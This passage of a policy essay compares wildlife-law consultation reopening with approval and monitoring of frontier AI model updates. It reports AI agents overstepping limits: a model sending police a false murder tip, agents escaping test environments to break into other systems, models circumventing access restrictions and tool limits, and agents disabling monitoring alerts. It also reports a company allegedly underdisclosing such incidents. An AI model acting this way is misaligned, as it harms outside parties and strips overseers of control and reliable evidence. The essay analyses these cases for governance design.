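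Money was another difference. The duck programme could use a survey that had been running since the 1950s, and the managers of the Northwest Forest Plan reported spending $50 million on monitoring. Most agencies have no such budget. A legal duty alone doesn't solve the problem. In a comment on *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters cites California's marine reserves, where the law required an adaptive approach but there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to find out which reserves worked. Frontier AI developers are much richer than wildlife agencies, but their monitoring teams still compete with product teams for staff and computing power. The approval should specify the resources for monitoring as well as the results it must deliver.

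The timing of the feedback also mattered. In the original duck scheme, each count arrived before the FWS set the next season. An AI developer that releases an update every month but needs three months to analyse its logs decides on each update without results from the previous three. It could speed up the analysis or slow down the releases. A family approval could require a minimum amount of monitoring data from each update before the developer releases the next.

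Finally, some mistakes were easier to undo than others. If hunters shoot too many mallards one autumn, the FWS can shorten the next season, and the ducks breed quickly. The endangered plants could not come back once the whole population had died. Monitoring is a good reason to approve an AI update only if the developer could still limit the damage after a bad result. If an assistant becomes too flattering, the developer can restore the old version, so monitoring is a sensible safeguard. It is a weak safeguard against a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because withdrawing the model would not erase what that person had already learned.

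In *Governing for Learning*, a preprint on the institutions that adaptive management needs, Johnson complains more generally that conservation agencies repeatedly make the same kinds of decision, but often without accumulating what they learn. AI developers make similar decisions far more often, so a record of their predictions and results could become useful within a year.

### How long it took to find a false murder tip

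AI developers already have some record of their own. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about actions that its Claude models had taken during testing and internal use. It described four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
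- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

In the best-known case, an AI model sent police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models it sells, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, with a police tip form. It submitted the form, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*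 (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

The tip did little damage because the police system treated it as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic's monitoring played no part in limiting the damage. The company found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it, and the public report came 11 days later. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", a criticism also reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

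Most of the delay therefore came before anyone at the company knew about the incident. A rule requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them would not have shortened that part of the delay. If the developer had been releasing updates on the first of each month under a family approval, it would have released two more, in August and September, before learning of the incident. An approval should limit both the time from an event to its detection and the time from detection to a report.

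Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". That was a good response, and stricter than anything the smelt plan required. But the company decided this after the event and could have decided otherwise. A family approval could make the same response a commitment by stating that agents lose live internet access whenever the monitoring fails.

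A company can miss an incident even when it is looking for one, as happened in an earlier search. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions, but the search missed a set of transcripts. The company discovered the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR, and found the fourth case, from January, in the transcripts it had missed.

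The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four serious cases and no others. The wider search is reassuring, but Claude could only find incidents in transcripts that the first scan had picked out. If each stage catches 90% of the real incidents that reach it, the two together catch about 81%. Claude is also Anthropic's own model, which could be a problem if it overlooks behaviour that it would be likely to repeat.

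The gap was found because an outside organisation was due to receive the records. Preparing data for somebody else can reveal that some of it is missing, which is a practical reason to send reports to an outside reviewer, even one who reads them quickly.

Anthropic has since described a faster kind of monitoring in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An automatic classifier checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This provides the quick feedback and fixed response that the smelt plan lacked. But it might not have stopped the false tip, because that test gave the model internet access on purpose. A monitor can only enforce the rules it has been given, so the developer still needs to search the logs for behavior that nobody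 anticipated.

### Why a missed report should reopen the approval

Nearly every reopening condition depends on monitoring, because incidents that nobody counts and logs that nobody searches can't trigger a reopening. A developer that stopped monitoring altogether would look the same on paper as one with a perfectly safe model. The loss of the endangered plants went unnoticed for this reason. The biological opinion was still in force, and no report had ever recorded a problem.

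A missing report is also evidence in itself. Suppose that a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has exceeded a limit. Developers within the limit send their reports on time 95% of the time. Those that have exceeded it do so only 60% of the time, because some are arguing internally about the figures and others would rather not send them. If no report arrives, the chance that this developer has exceeded the limit becomes:

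(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.47

These numbers are invented, but a missed deadline should make the reviewer more worried as long as developers with bad results are more likely to miss it. If missing a deadline has no consequences, the approval also gives developers a reason to stay silent.

Reports are sometimes late because somebody is ill or a server fails, and reopening a whole safety case over that seems excessive. A short grace period, perhaps two weeks for a quarterly report, would deal with most of these cases. An illness that stops the monitoring of a frontier model for longer than that is a safety problem, because it means that only one person knew how to do it. The reassessment can also be brief if the data exist and turn out to be fine.

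The duck programme suggests one possible exception. The FWS cancelled its spring survey in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, and used its models to predict the number of mallards instead. This was reasonable because the predictions drew on decades of counts and duck numbers change slowly from year to year. A new family of AI models has neither advantage. An approval might allow a developer to fill a gap in the monitoring data with predictions after several years of accurate ones, but not at the start.

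A condition on missed reports shouldn't replace limits on harm, for the same reason that fence inspections couldn't protect the fish in the Coronado grazing case. A missing report means only that the reviewer can no longer tell whether the model is safe.

The approval should specify what each report must contain, because otherwise a developer could meet the deadline with an empty one. At a minimum, the report should give the share of all activity, including internal use and testing, that the monitoring covered, the number of incidents, and the longest time any went undetected. It should also estimate the share of incidents that the monitoring catches, which the developer can measure by having a separate team plant harmless fake incidents in the logs. If the monitoring finds 45 out of 50, it catches roughly 90% of incidents like those. A report that leaves out these figures should count as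 missing, and so should one showing that the monitoring covered much less than the approval requires.

Under the wildlife system, an approval stayed in force unless a busy biologist noticed that a report was overdue and acted. The GAO's findings also suggest that a family approval should instead lapse at the end of each reporting period unless a complete report has arrived. The developer, which wants to keep releasing updates, would then be responsible for making sure that each report was complete and on time.

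## Who decides that a condition has been met

Some reopening conditions, such as a late report, are easy to check. Others require someone to judge whether a strange test result undermines the safety argument, or whether an incident at another company matters. Under most current AI policies, that person has a conflict of interest because they work for the company that wants to keep releasing updates.

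### Why an honest company may reopen too late

The conflict of interest doesn't require anyone to lie. In the earlier example, a reassessment cost 100 staff days, a missed problem cost the equivalent of 10,000, and reopening was worthwhile once the probability of a problem exceeded 1%. Suppose that reopening also delays a release, which costs the company another 400 staff days' worth of revenue. Suppose too that the company would bear only a quarter of the harm from a missed problem, because the rest would fall on customers and strangers. If the probability of a problem is *p*, reopening pays for the company only when:

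*p* × 0.25 × 10,000 > 100 + 400, or *p* > 20%

The delay may also be a loss to the public, if people are waiting for something useful. Even with the full loss from the delay counted, society's threshold is 500 ÷ 10,000, or 5%. A company that estimated every figure correctly would still leave the case closed at a probability of 10% or 15%.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects on similar grounds to AI companies policing themselves. He points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed rules for the industry. The objection holds even if the chief executive is sincere.

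### Who has to ask for reinitiation

American wildlife law used to make two agencies responsible for requesting that a consultation be reopened. Casemine's *Reinitiation of formal consultation* (2016) reproduces the older rule, which said the request had to be made by "the Federal agency or by the Service", meaning the action agency or the consulting agency. The Ninth Circuit read those words literally in a 2008 salmon case and wrote that both agencies had the duty.

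The wildlife agencies deleted "or by the Service" in the Federal Register's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Regulations for Interagency Cooperation* (2024), a final rule that took effect on 6 May 2024. They reasoned that the duty belongs to the agency that controls the action, and that they could still tell that agency when they thought a condition had occurred. The federal court in northern California struck down this change in March 2026.

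The deletion had a limited effect because the consulting wildlife agency could never order anyone to reopen a consultation. But it did remove a reason for the agency to speak up. Under the older wording, an outside group could argue that the agency had broken the law by noticing a problem and keeping quiet.

The action agency also makes the final decision. Under Section 402.15(a) of the Code of Federal Regulations, it determines "whether and in what manner to proceed" after it receives the biological opinion. But as the Supreme Court explained in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency that ignores the opinion may lose its protection from liability for take, and its staff could face penalties.

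Action agencies sometimes ask to reopen a consultation without a court order. According to a *Joint Stipulation and Motion to Stay* (2024), the two federal bureaus that oversee offshore oil asked in March 2024 to reopen the consultation on drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The opinion from that consultation was nearly six years old, and a lawsuit followed in April.

### Suits by outsiders

The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue to stop a violation, including one by a federal agency. The person must first notify the government and the alleged violator in writing, then generally wait 60 days, which gives the agency a chance to reopen the consultation without a trial. Plaintiffs can't win damages, but the court may order the other side to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs, so a small group can afford to bring a good case.

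People who think the wildlife agencies are too strict can use the same provision. The plaintiffs in *Bennett* were ranchers and irrigation districts that wanted more water. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, plaintiffs use the citizen-suit provision to claim that an action agency broke its duties, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which has no 60-day wait, to claim that the consulting agency wrote a bad opinion.

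Plaintiffs must also show that the violation injures them. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that two people who had seen endangered animals' habitats abroad and hoped to return could not sue, because they had no definite plans to go back. An outsider who wanted to reopen an AI safety case before any harm had occurred might have the same difficulty.

Judges generally ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which depends on whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave an explanation that makes sense. They don't decide for themselves whether a fish is in danger. An agency that explains a debatable scientific judgement well in writing will often win, but if it never considered whether to reopen, the court has no judgement to defer to.

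For AI, the requirement to give reasons is probably more useful than the lawsuit. A developer that decides not to reopen its safety case should have to write down what happened, which claim it checked and why the claim still holds. Someone who later reads several of these notes could tell whether the developer had been careful or had made excuses.

### The No Surprises rule

Private landowners worry that the government will reopen an approval after they have spent money relying on it. Since 1982, a landowner has been able to get a permit for accidental take by following a habitat conservation plan, which commits the owner to protect or restore habitat. Few landowners wanted one at first, and the government approved only 14 plans in the first ten years.

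In 1994 the Clinton administration promised landowners "No Surprises", and in 1998 it made the promise a regulation. By then the government had approved more than 200 plans. It's reasonable to think that the certainty attracted people, though officials were also promoting the plans heavily.

Under the rule, a changed circumstance is one that the people writing the plan could reasonably anticipate, such as a fire in a forest that often burns. An unforeseen circumstance is one that they could not reasonably anticipate and that makes things substantially worse for the species.

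Suppose a timber company's conservation plan sets aside 3,000 acres for a rare woodpecker. If the plan says the company will replant after a fire, the company has to do so at its own expense. If a previously unknown disease then kills half the woodpeckers, the government can ask for adjustments within the existing plan, but it can't demand more land, more money or new limits on logging without the company's consent. The government has to prove that the disease was unforeseen, and it has to find the money for any further rescue effort.

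The company also benefits from the plan's omissions. If fires were foreseeable but the plan didn't mention them, the government still can't demand new measures as long as the company is carrying out the plan properly.

Conservation scientists objected from the start that unexpected changes happen in nature whatever the government promises in a permit, and critics pointed out that the government had set aside no money to pay for them. The Spirit of the Sage Council, an environmental group, sued over the No Surprises policy in 1996. The government agreed to take public comments on the policy, and the group then challenged the resulting regulation. In 2003 a federal judge in Washington struck down a companion rule on revoking permits because the government had adopted it without proper public comment, and sent the No Surprises rule back for reconsideration. The government reissued the companion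 rule in 2004, and the court upheld both rules in 2007.

The promise is less absolute than its name suggests, because the companion rule lets the government revoke a permit if continuing the permitted activity would jeopardise a species and nobody has fixed the problem in time.

An AI developer could make the landowner's argument, since it may spend heavily on products that depend on an approval. But the landowner has usually given up something in return. The government can also buy more habitat if it has to, whereas nobody can buy extra safety for a model that turns out to help people make weapons. The developer also knows far more about its model than any regulator does, so making the public bear the consequences of unexpected problems would reward the developer for not looking for them.

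The plan for changed circumstances is worth copying, as long as omissions count against the developer. Developers could also have certainty about the process. For example, an approval might include a promise that nobody will reopen the case over evidence that a reassessment has already cleared.

### How often review stopped a project

Outside review need not block projects, though much of the resistance to it rests on the belief that it does. *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Malcom and Li, 2015) analyses all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) recorded under Section 7 of the Act from January 2008 to April 2015, of which 6,829 were formal. It reports no project that the FWS stopped or extensively altered by concluding that it would jeopardise a species or damage critical habitat. The median formal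 consultation took about two months, well under the 135 days that the rules allow.

Both researchers worked for Defenders of Wildlife, an advocacy group, but the figures came from the government's database. Whether a project was "extensively altered" is more open to argument. In December 2008 the FWS concluded that the California pumps would jeopardise the delta smelt, and water users fought the resulting limits on pumping for years. The study also leaves out the National Marine Fisheries Service and could not include projects that people abandoned or redesigned before asking for a consultation.

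The result is strong evidence that review does not routinely stop projects. It is weaker evidence that review works, because a reviewer who always finds a way to approve would produce the same numbers. For AI approvals, it would help to record what changed during each review. If a reviewer clears 50 reopened cases without changing anything, either the conditions for reopening are too sensitive or the reviewer approves too easily.

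### Company officers and boards

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the main decisions are made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the policy. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, managers decide, and a board committee oversees the process. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that such policies commonly state an intention to set up internal and external oversight.

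Officers see the evidence first and can act within hours, so any sensible approval would let them reopen the case, but letting them decide alone that it should stay closed is a problem.

A board is less involved with the product than managers are. When Anthropic announced its first policy in 2023, it said that any change needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*). That rule covers changes to the policy's wording but not how the policy is applied, because a board can approve the words "significantly more capable" without deciding whether a particular model meets them. Directors also rely on what managers tell them, so safety staff would need a way to reach the board directly.

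### Outside evaluators

In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei describes this as "employee-like access" and writes that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could learn of an odd result when the staff do, instead of waiting for a quarterly report.

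Outside evaluators have less information. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some say they now sometimes get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. With so little time, an evaluator may have to accept the company's account of what changed.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Even with that condition, an evaluator that wants to be hired again would have a reason to favor the company.

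An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator choosing the evaluator.

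Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out California's SB 53, calls on the state to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The later moves of three contributors to the study show how small the field is. One has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

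### Regulators, and the argument over new laws

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of any AI regulator discussed so far. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. The European Commission, which the Office is part of, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal warning about a model. But under the Code of Practice, the developer judges first whether its justification still holds, and the AI Office may not know there is anything to question.

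The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could include a review of every decision not to reopen a case. But the audits may not happen, because a Senate draft bill would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and pacing the frontier. He opposes a general pause. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he wants independent audits and suggests the government could have authority to block training or releases. They note that no new laws had followed his first essay, eleven weeks earlier.

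The October draft bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. That bar is defensible for blocking a model, but it would be far too high for reopening a safety case, since the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met it.

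David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues mainly that a large developer can spread the fixed costs of audits and embedded evaluators over a single model family, while firms that build many small custom models can't. In October he had objected that the draft bill's threshold, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

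He has a point, and family approvals would strengthen it, because they save the most work for developers with the largest families of updates. But the cost argument is a better reason to exempt small developers than to let large ones judge themselves. California already limits its heaviest duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The harder cases are small models that anyone can download and modify. VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates consider these dangerous too.

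### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can overrule a company's judgement even without a special AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

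Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Anyone checking an incident limit against public disclosures would therefore have seen about a third of the total. The attorney general says OpenAI refused to give details of the rest, even under subpoena.

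No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them, a small sum for either. A court might count differently, and the state is also seeking profits and binding orders to change how OpenAI works. Those orders could matter a great deal, but they would come long after the attack. A citizen suit over a family approval would also take effect too late unless the approval lapsed automatically while the suit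 was pending.

### What each judge would need to know

| Judge | Information it would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company officers | Every test result, including failed runs, and any staff objections | They gain from continuing |
| Board | Direct reports from safety staff, and the notes on decisions not to reopen | It sees mostly what managers choose to show it |
| Outside evaluators | Raw logs, the unreleased models, and weeks to study them | They may depend on the company for access and fees |
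| EU AI Office | The Model Report, a list of every update since, and prompt incident reports | It may not know when to ask |
| Illinois auditors | A dated log of updates and of each decision about reopening | They check once a year, from 2028 |
| Courts | The approval's exact terms, and records of who knew what and when | They are slow and usually act after harm |

Almost everything in the middle column comes from the developer. According to Boone's report, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this, an evaluator could read every log and still miss the event. The developer should send copies of its logs, as it creates them, to storage that neither its models nor its product teams can alter.

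### Dividing the decision

No single judge on that list is good enough, so an approval should divide the work among them. Exceeding a measured limit should reopen the case automatically. If the virology score rises by more than the permitted five points, the case reopens, just as Hawaii's fishery closes when it reaches its turtle cap.

For conditions that need judgement, several people should each be able to reopen the case alone. Suppose that the responsible officer, an embedded evaluator and a regulator would each recognise a real problem 60% of the time. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

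1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the three judges wrongly reopens the case for 5% of harmless events, together they reopen it for about 14%. That is tolerable if most reopenings begin with a short check. The 94% is optimistic, though, because three people reading the same incomplete log will tend to miss the same things.

Closing a reopened case should be harder than reopening it. The developer can supply evidence and argue that nothing is wrong, but an outside reviewer it didn't choose should make the decision and publish the reasons, leaving out only dangerous details. The case stays open until the reviewer is satisfied, which gives the developer a good reason to answer questions quickly.

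## What may continue while the case is reassessed

Reopening a safety case changes little if the developer keeps running the model and releasing updates while the reviewer works. A developer that likes this arrangement has no reason to hurry. So an approval has to specify in advance what stops during a reassessment. American wildlife law has had a rule on this since 1978, but oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico shows how much can continue despite it.

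### No irreversible commitments

During a consultation, section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act bars the action agency and any company applying for a permit from making an "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out safer alternatives. Section 402.09 of the wildlife rules applies the same ban to a reopened consultation.

In the bridge example, the agency could still survey the river and draw up plans while the consultation was open. It could not pour foundations into the spawning bed, because after that nobody would seriously consider moving the bridge upstream.

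Courts have had to decide which commitments are irreversible. The Ninth Circuit held in *Lane County Audubon Society v. Jamison* (1992) that timber sales always are. In *North Slope Borough v. Andrus* (1980), the D.C. Circuit let the government sell oil leases off Alaska because officials could still control what the companies did at later stages. That reasoning is sound only if officials are prepared to say no after companies have paid for their leases.

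Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act preserves alternatives during a consultation by barring new commitments that would rule them out. It doesn't stop a dam from killing salmon every day in the meantime, because those deaths don't commit anyone to anything new. Other parts of the Act address that harm, though less strictly than one might expect. An operator that continues after exceeding its take limit, the amount of harm to a species it is allowed to cause, loses its protection from liability, but 50 CFR 402.14(i) doesn't require it to shut down.

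An AI developer can make irreversible commitments too:

- publishing a model's parameters;
- training a successor on the model's output;
- deleting the previous version, or the logs that a reviewer would need;
- signing a long contract that promises a customer the version in doubt.

An approval should ban all of these during the short first check and as soon as anyone reopens the case. Publishing parameters can't be undone, and waiting two days to publish them does almost no harm.

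### How courts decide whether to set an approval aside

A judge who finds an approval unlawful has a similar problem, because cancelling it at once may also cause harm. American courts commonly use a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a D.C. Circuit case about fees charged to nuclear companies. The court weighs how serious the defect is, including how likely the agency is to reach the same result properly, against the disruption that cancelling would cause. The commission had explained its fees badly, but the court left them in place while it tried again, because it might well have been able to justify them and cancelling would have meant refunds.

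A court can also set aside only the defective part, as the judge in the coal-mining case did.

The test is reasonable for fees, but for AI it would give the developer with the most users the best argument for carrying on, because disruption grows with the number of people who depend on the product. A dangerous fault in that developer's model could also do the most damage. A developer could strengthen its argument by failing to keep an older version ready. An approval should require a working fallback from the start and give no weight to disruption that a fallback would have prevented.

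Cancelling an approval can also remove protections. For example, a biological opinion often contains conditions, such as speed limits for ships, that may lapse if the opinion is cancelled. If a reviewer suspends a family approval, the developer should still have to monitor the model and maintain its safeguards.

### Sixteen years in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and more than three million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. Drilling in the Gulf relied on a 2007 biological opinion from the National Marine Fisheries Service. The Service had not expected a spill near that size when it wrote the opinion. On 30 July 2010, the offshore regulator asked to reopen the consultation.

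The government had already paused deepwater drilling over concerns about well safety, and it lifted the pause that October. Drilling and lease sales then went ahead under the conditions of the 2007 opinion, along with some measures that the regulator itself required. In 2012 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, rejected a challenge to one of Shell's exploration plans, holding that reopening the consultation did not by itself invalidate the old opinion. The rule makes sense because agencies would avoid asking for a second look if asking cancelled their approval, but it also meant that nothing forced anyone to finish the consultation.

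The National Marine Fisheries Service issued its new opinion on 13 March 2020, almost ten years after the request. According to *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), the opinion covered all federally regulated oil and gas work in the Gulf, and the agency concluded that this work would jeopardise the Rice's whale. Scientists think only about 50 of these whales are left. Drilling could continue because the agency attached conditions meant to prevent the loss of the species.

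Environmental groups sued. In 2023, while the lawsuit and another reopened consultation were under way, the regulator recommended that ships slow to 10 knots and avoid travelling at night across a wider band of the whale's habitat. When it tried to require these measures of buyers of new leases, a federal judge in Louisiana ordered it to remove them from the lease terms. Interim protections are hard to add during a dispute if the approval does not already contain them.

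In August 2024, a federal court in Maryland ruled the 2020 opinion unlawful. According to Noe and colleagues' summary of the ruling, the agency had underestimated the risk of another large spill. It had also relied on whale and sturgeon numbers from before the 2010 disaster, even though that disaster was the reason for reopening the consultation.

The judge, Deborah Boardman, accepted that a gap in legal cover would disrupt the industry, so she postponed the effect of her ruling, first to 20 December 2024 and then to 21 May 2025. Drilling continued in the meantime under the opinion she had found unlawful, and the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a replacement on 20 May 2025.

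The agency had taken nearly ten years without a fixed deadline and nine months with one. It could reuse earlier work the second time, so the comparison somewhat overstates the deadline's effect. Still, unlike the 2010 request, the deadline carried a consequence that the whole industry wanted to avoid.

### The exemption

The replacement opinion required a new system for tracking whales and ships in real time. Environmental groups sued over the opinion the day it came out, arguing that it repeated old errors. Oil companies had appealed against the 2024 ruling, but an appeals court held in June 2025 that the new opinion had made their appeal moot, leaving nothing to decide (Farah (2025), in *Court ends case over Gulf of Mexico environmental analysis*).

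Then the government exempted the programme from the Act's requirements altogether. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", can exempt a project from Section 7, and must do so if the Secretary of Defense finds an exemption necessary for national security. Secretary Hegseth made that finding on 13 March 2026, and the committee voted unanimously for the exemption on 31 March. OPB's *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reports that nobody had used the national security provision before. Hegseth argued that lawsuits threatened energy supplies during the war with Iran, according to Matthew Brown of the Associated Press.

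According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), the exemption lasts as long as the current drilling programme, through 2029. Companies no longer have to build the whale-tracking system, but protections the regulators wrote into their own programme, such as ship speed limits, still apply. So does the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which has no equivalent exemption. Most drilling should therefore continue much as before.

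In late June, Judge Boardman dismissed the challenge to the 2025 opinion as moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026). Other suits challenged the exemption itself. The Justice Department argued that one of them was in the wrong court because only appeals courts can review such a decision (Bloomberg Law, *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues*, 2026). By 20 November, a court had ended a fourth lawsuit over Gulf drilling (WORLD, *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling*, 2026).

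Drilling continued almost throughout, first under an opinion that the spill had made outdated, then under one that a court found unlawful, then under one that no court ever fully reviewed, and finally under an exemption. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* says the Act had never led officials to deny a permit or reject a development plan in the Gulf. Earthjustice represents groups suing the government and wants to show that the exemption was unnecessary, but its claim fits the history above fairly well.

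Hegseth based his finding on the possibility that a court would stop production by striking down the 2025 opinion. A remedy that shuts down everything creates pressure for a blanket exemption. An AI developer that had to take all its products offline the day somebody reopened its safety case would also look for a way to avoid the shutdown, and governments that rely on its models might help. Smaller interim restrictions, agreed beforehand, would be easier to enforce.

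### Four choices for a developer

The mildest response is to freeze new updates. Versions already in use stay in use, and the developer releases nothing further under the approval until the reviewer has finished. A freeze should still allow fixes that only strengthen a safeguard to go through the faster route. A freeze does not address harm that the current version is already causing.

A developer can also return to the last version that the safety case covered, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. This works well if the update caused the fault and the old version is still available. Developers should practise the switch, because they may have reassigned computing capacity, and customers may have changed their software, since the old version was in use.

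Restricting tools or users removes the route to harm without changing the model. Anthropic imposed this kind of restriction when it suspended live internet access in its evaluations. The developer could disable the biology assistant's file downloads, or let it answer detailed questions about viruses only for laboratories the developer has checked.

The last option is to continue under a deadline. It suits cases where the doubt is modest and withdrawal would hurt people, such as when a hospital uses the model to spot urgent referrals. The deadline should work like Judge Boardman's, with the approval lapsing on that date unless the developer has satisfied the reviewer. A deadline of weeks would be better than one of months, and an extension should require new evidence rather than an explanation of why the work is late.

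The right choice depends on which condition somebody has met:

| Condition met | What happens in the meantime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new checkpoint exceeds a limit before release | Hold it back and keep the current version | Nobody depends on the checkpoint yet |
| A released update exceeds a limit that its predecessor met | Return to the predecessor | The update probably caused the change |
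| Somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every version | Restrict the affected subject or users | An older version has the same weakness |
| Agents get out of a test environment | Cut off their tools and internet access, and freeze updates | The danger comes from what they can reach |
| The developer never hired the promised monitoring team | Limit use to what existing staff can monitor | The safety argument relied on the team |
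| A report is overdue, with no sign of harm | Freeze updates; the current version continues under a short deadline | The reviewer has lost sight of the risk |
| A model may have altered the evidence | Freeze updates and return to a version whose evidence it could not have reached | Recent test results may be false |

When several conditions apply at once, the developer should follow the strictest response. These responses are defaults for ordinary harms. If the case concerns a biological weapon, even an overdue report may justify restricting the model until the data arrive.

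How long the reassessment will take also matters. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the fault is real, and that a real fault does harm worth *h* for each week the model stays in full use. A restriction costs *c* a week, plus a one-off cost *S* for making the switch. If the reassessment takes *T* weeks, restricting the model is worthwhile when:

*p* × *h* × *T* > *c* × *T* + *S*

Say that *p* is 10%, *h* is 500 staff days, *c* is 20 and *S* is 60. Full use then does expected harm worth 50 staff days a week, while the restriction imposes a burden of 20 a week plus the initial 60. The totals are equal after two weeks, so keeping the model in full use makes sense during a two-day check but not during a three-month reassessment. People tend to underestimate how long reviews will take, and the Gulf consultation is an extreme example. If a first check has not settled the matter within a few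 days, the developer should impose the restriction and stop relying on the original estimate.

The formula is less useful for catastrophic harm, where *h* is so large that restricting the model is justified from the first hour, even at a low probability.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

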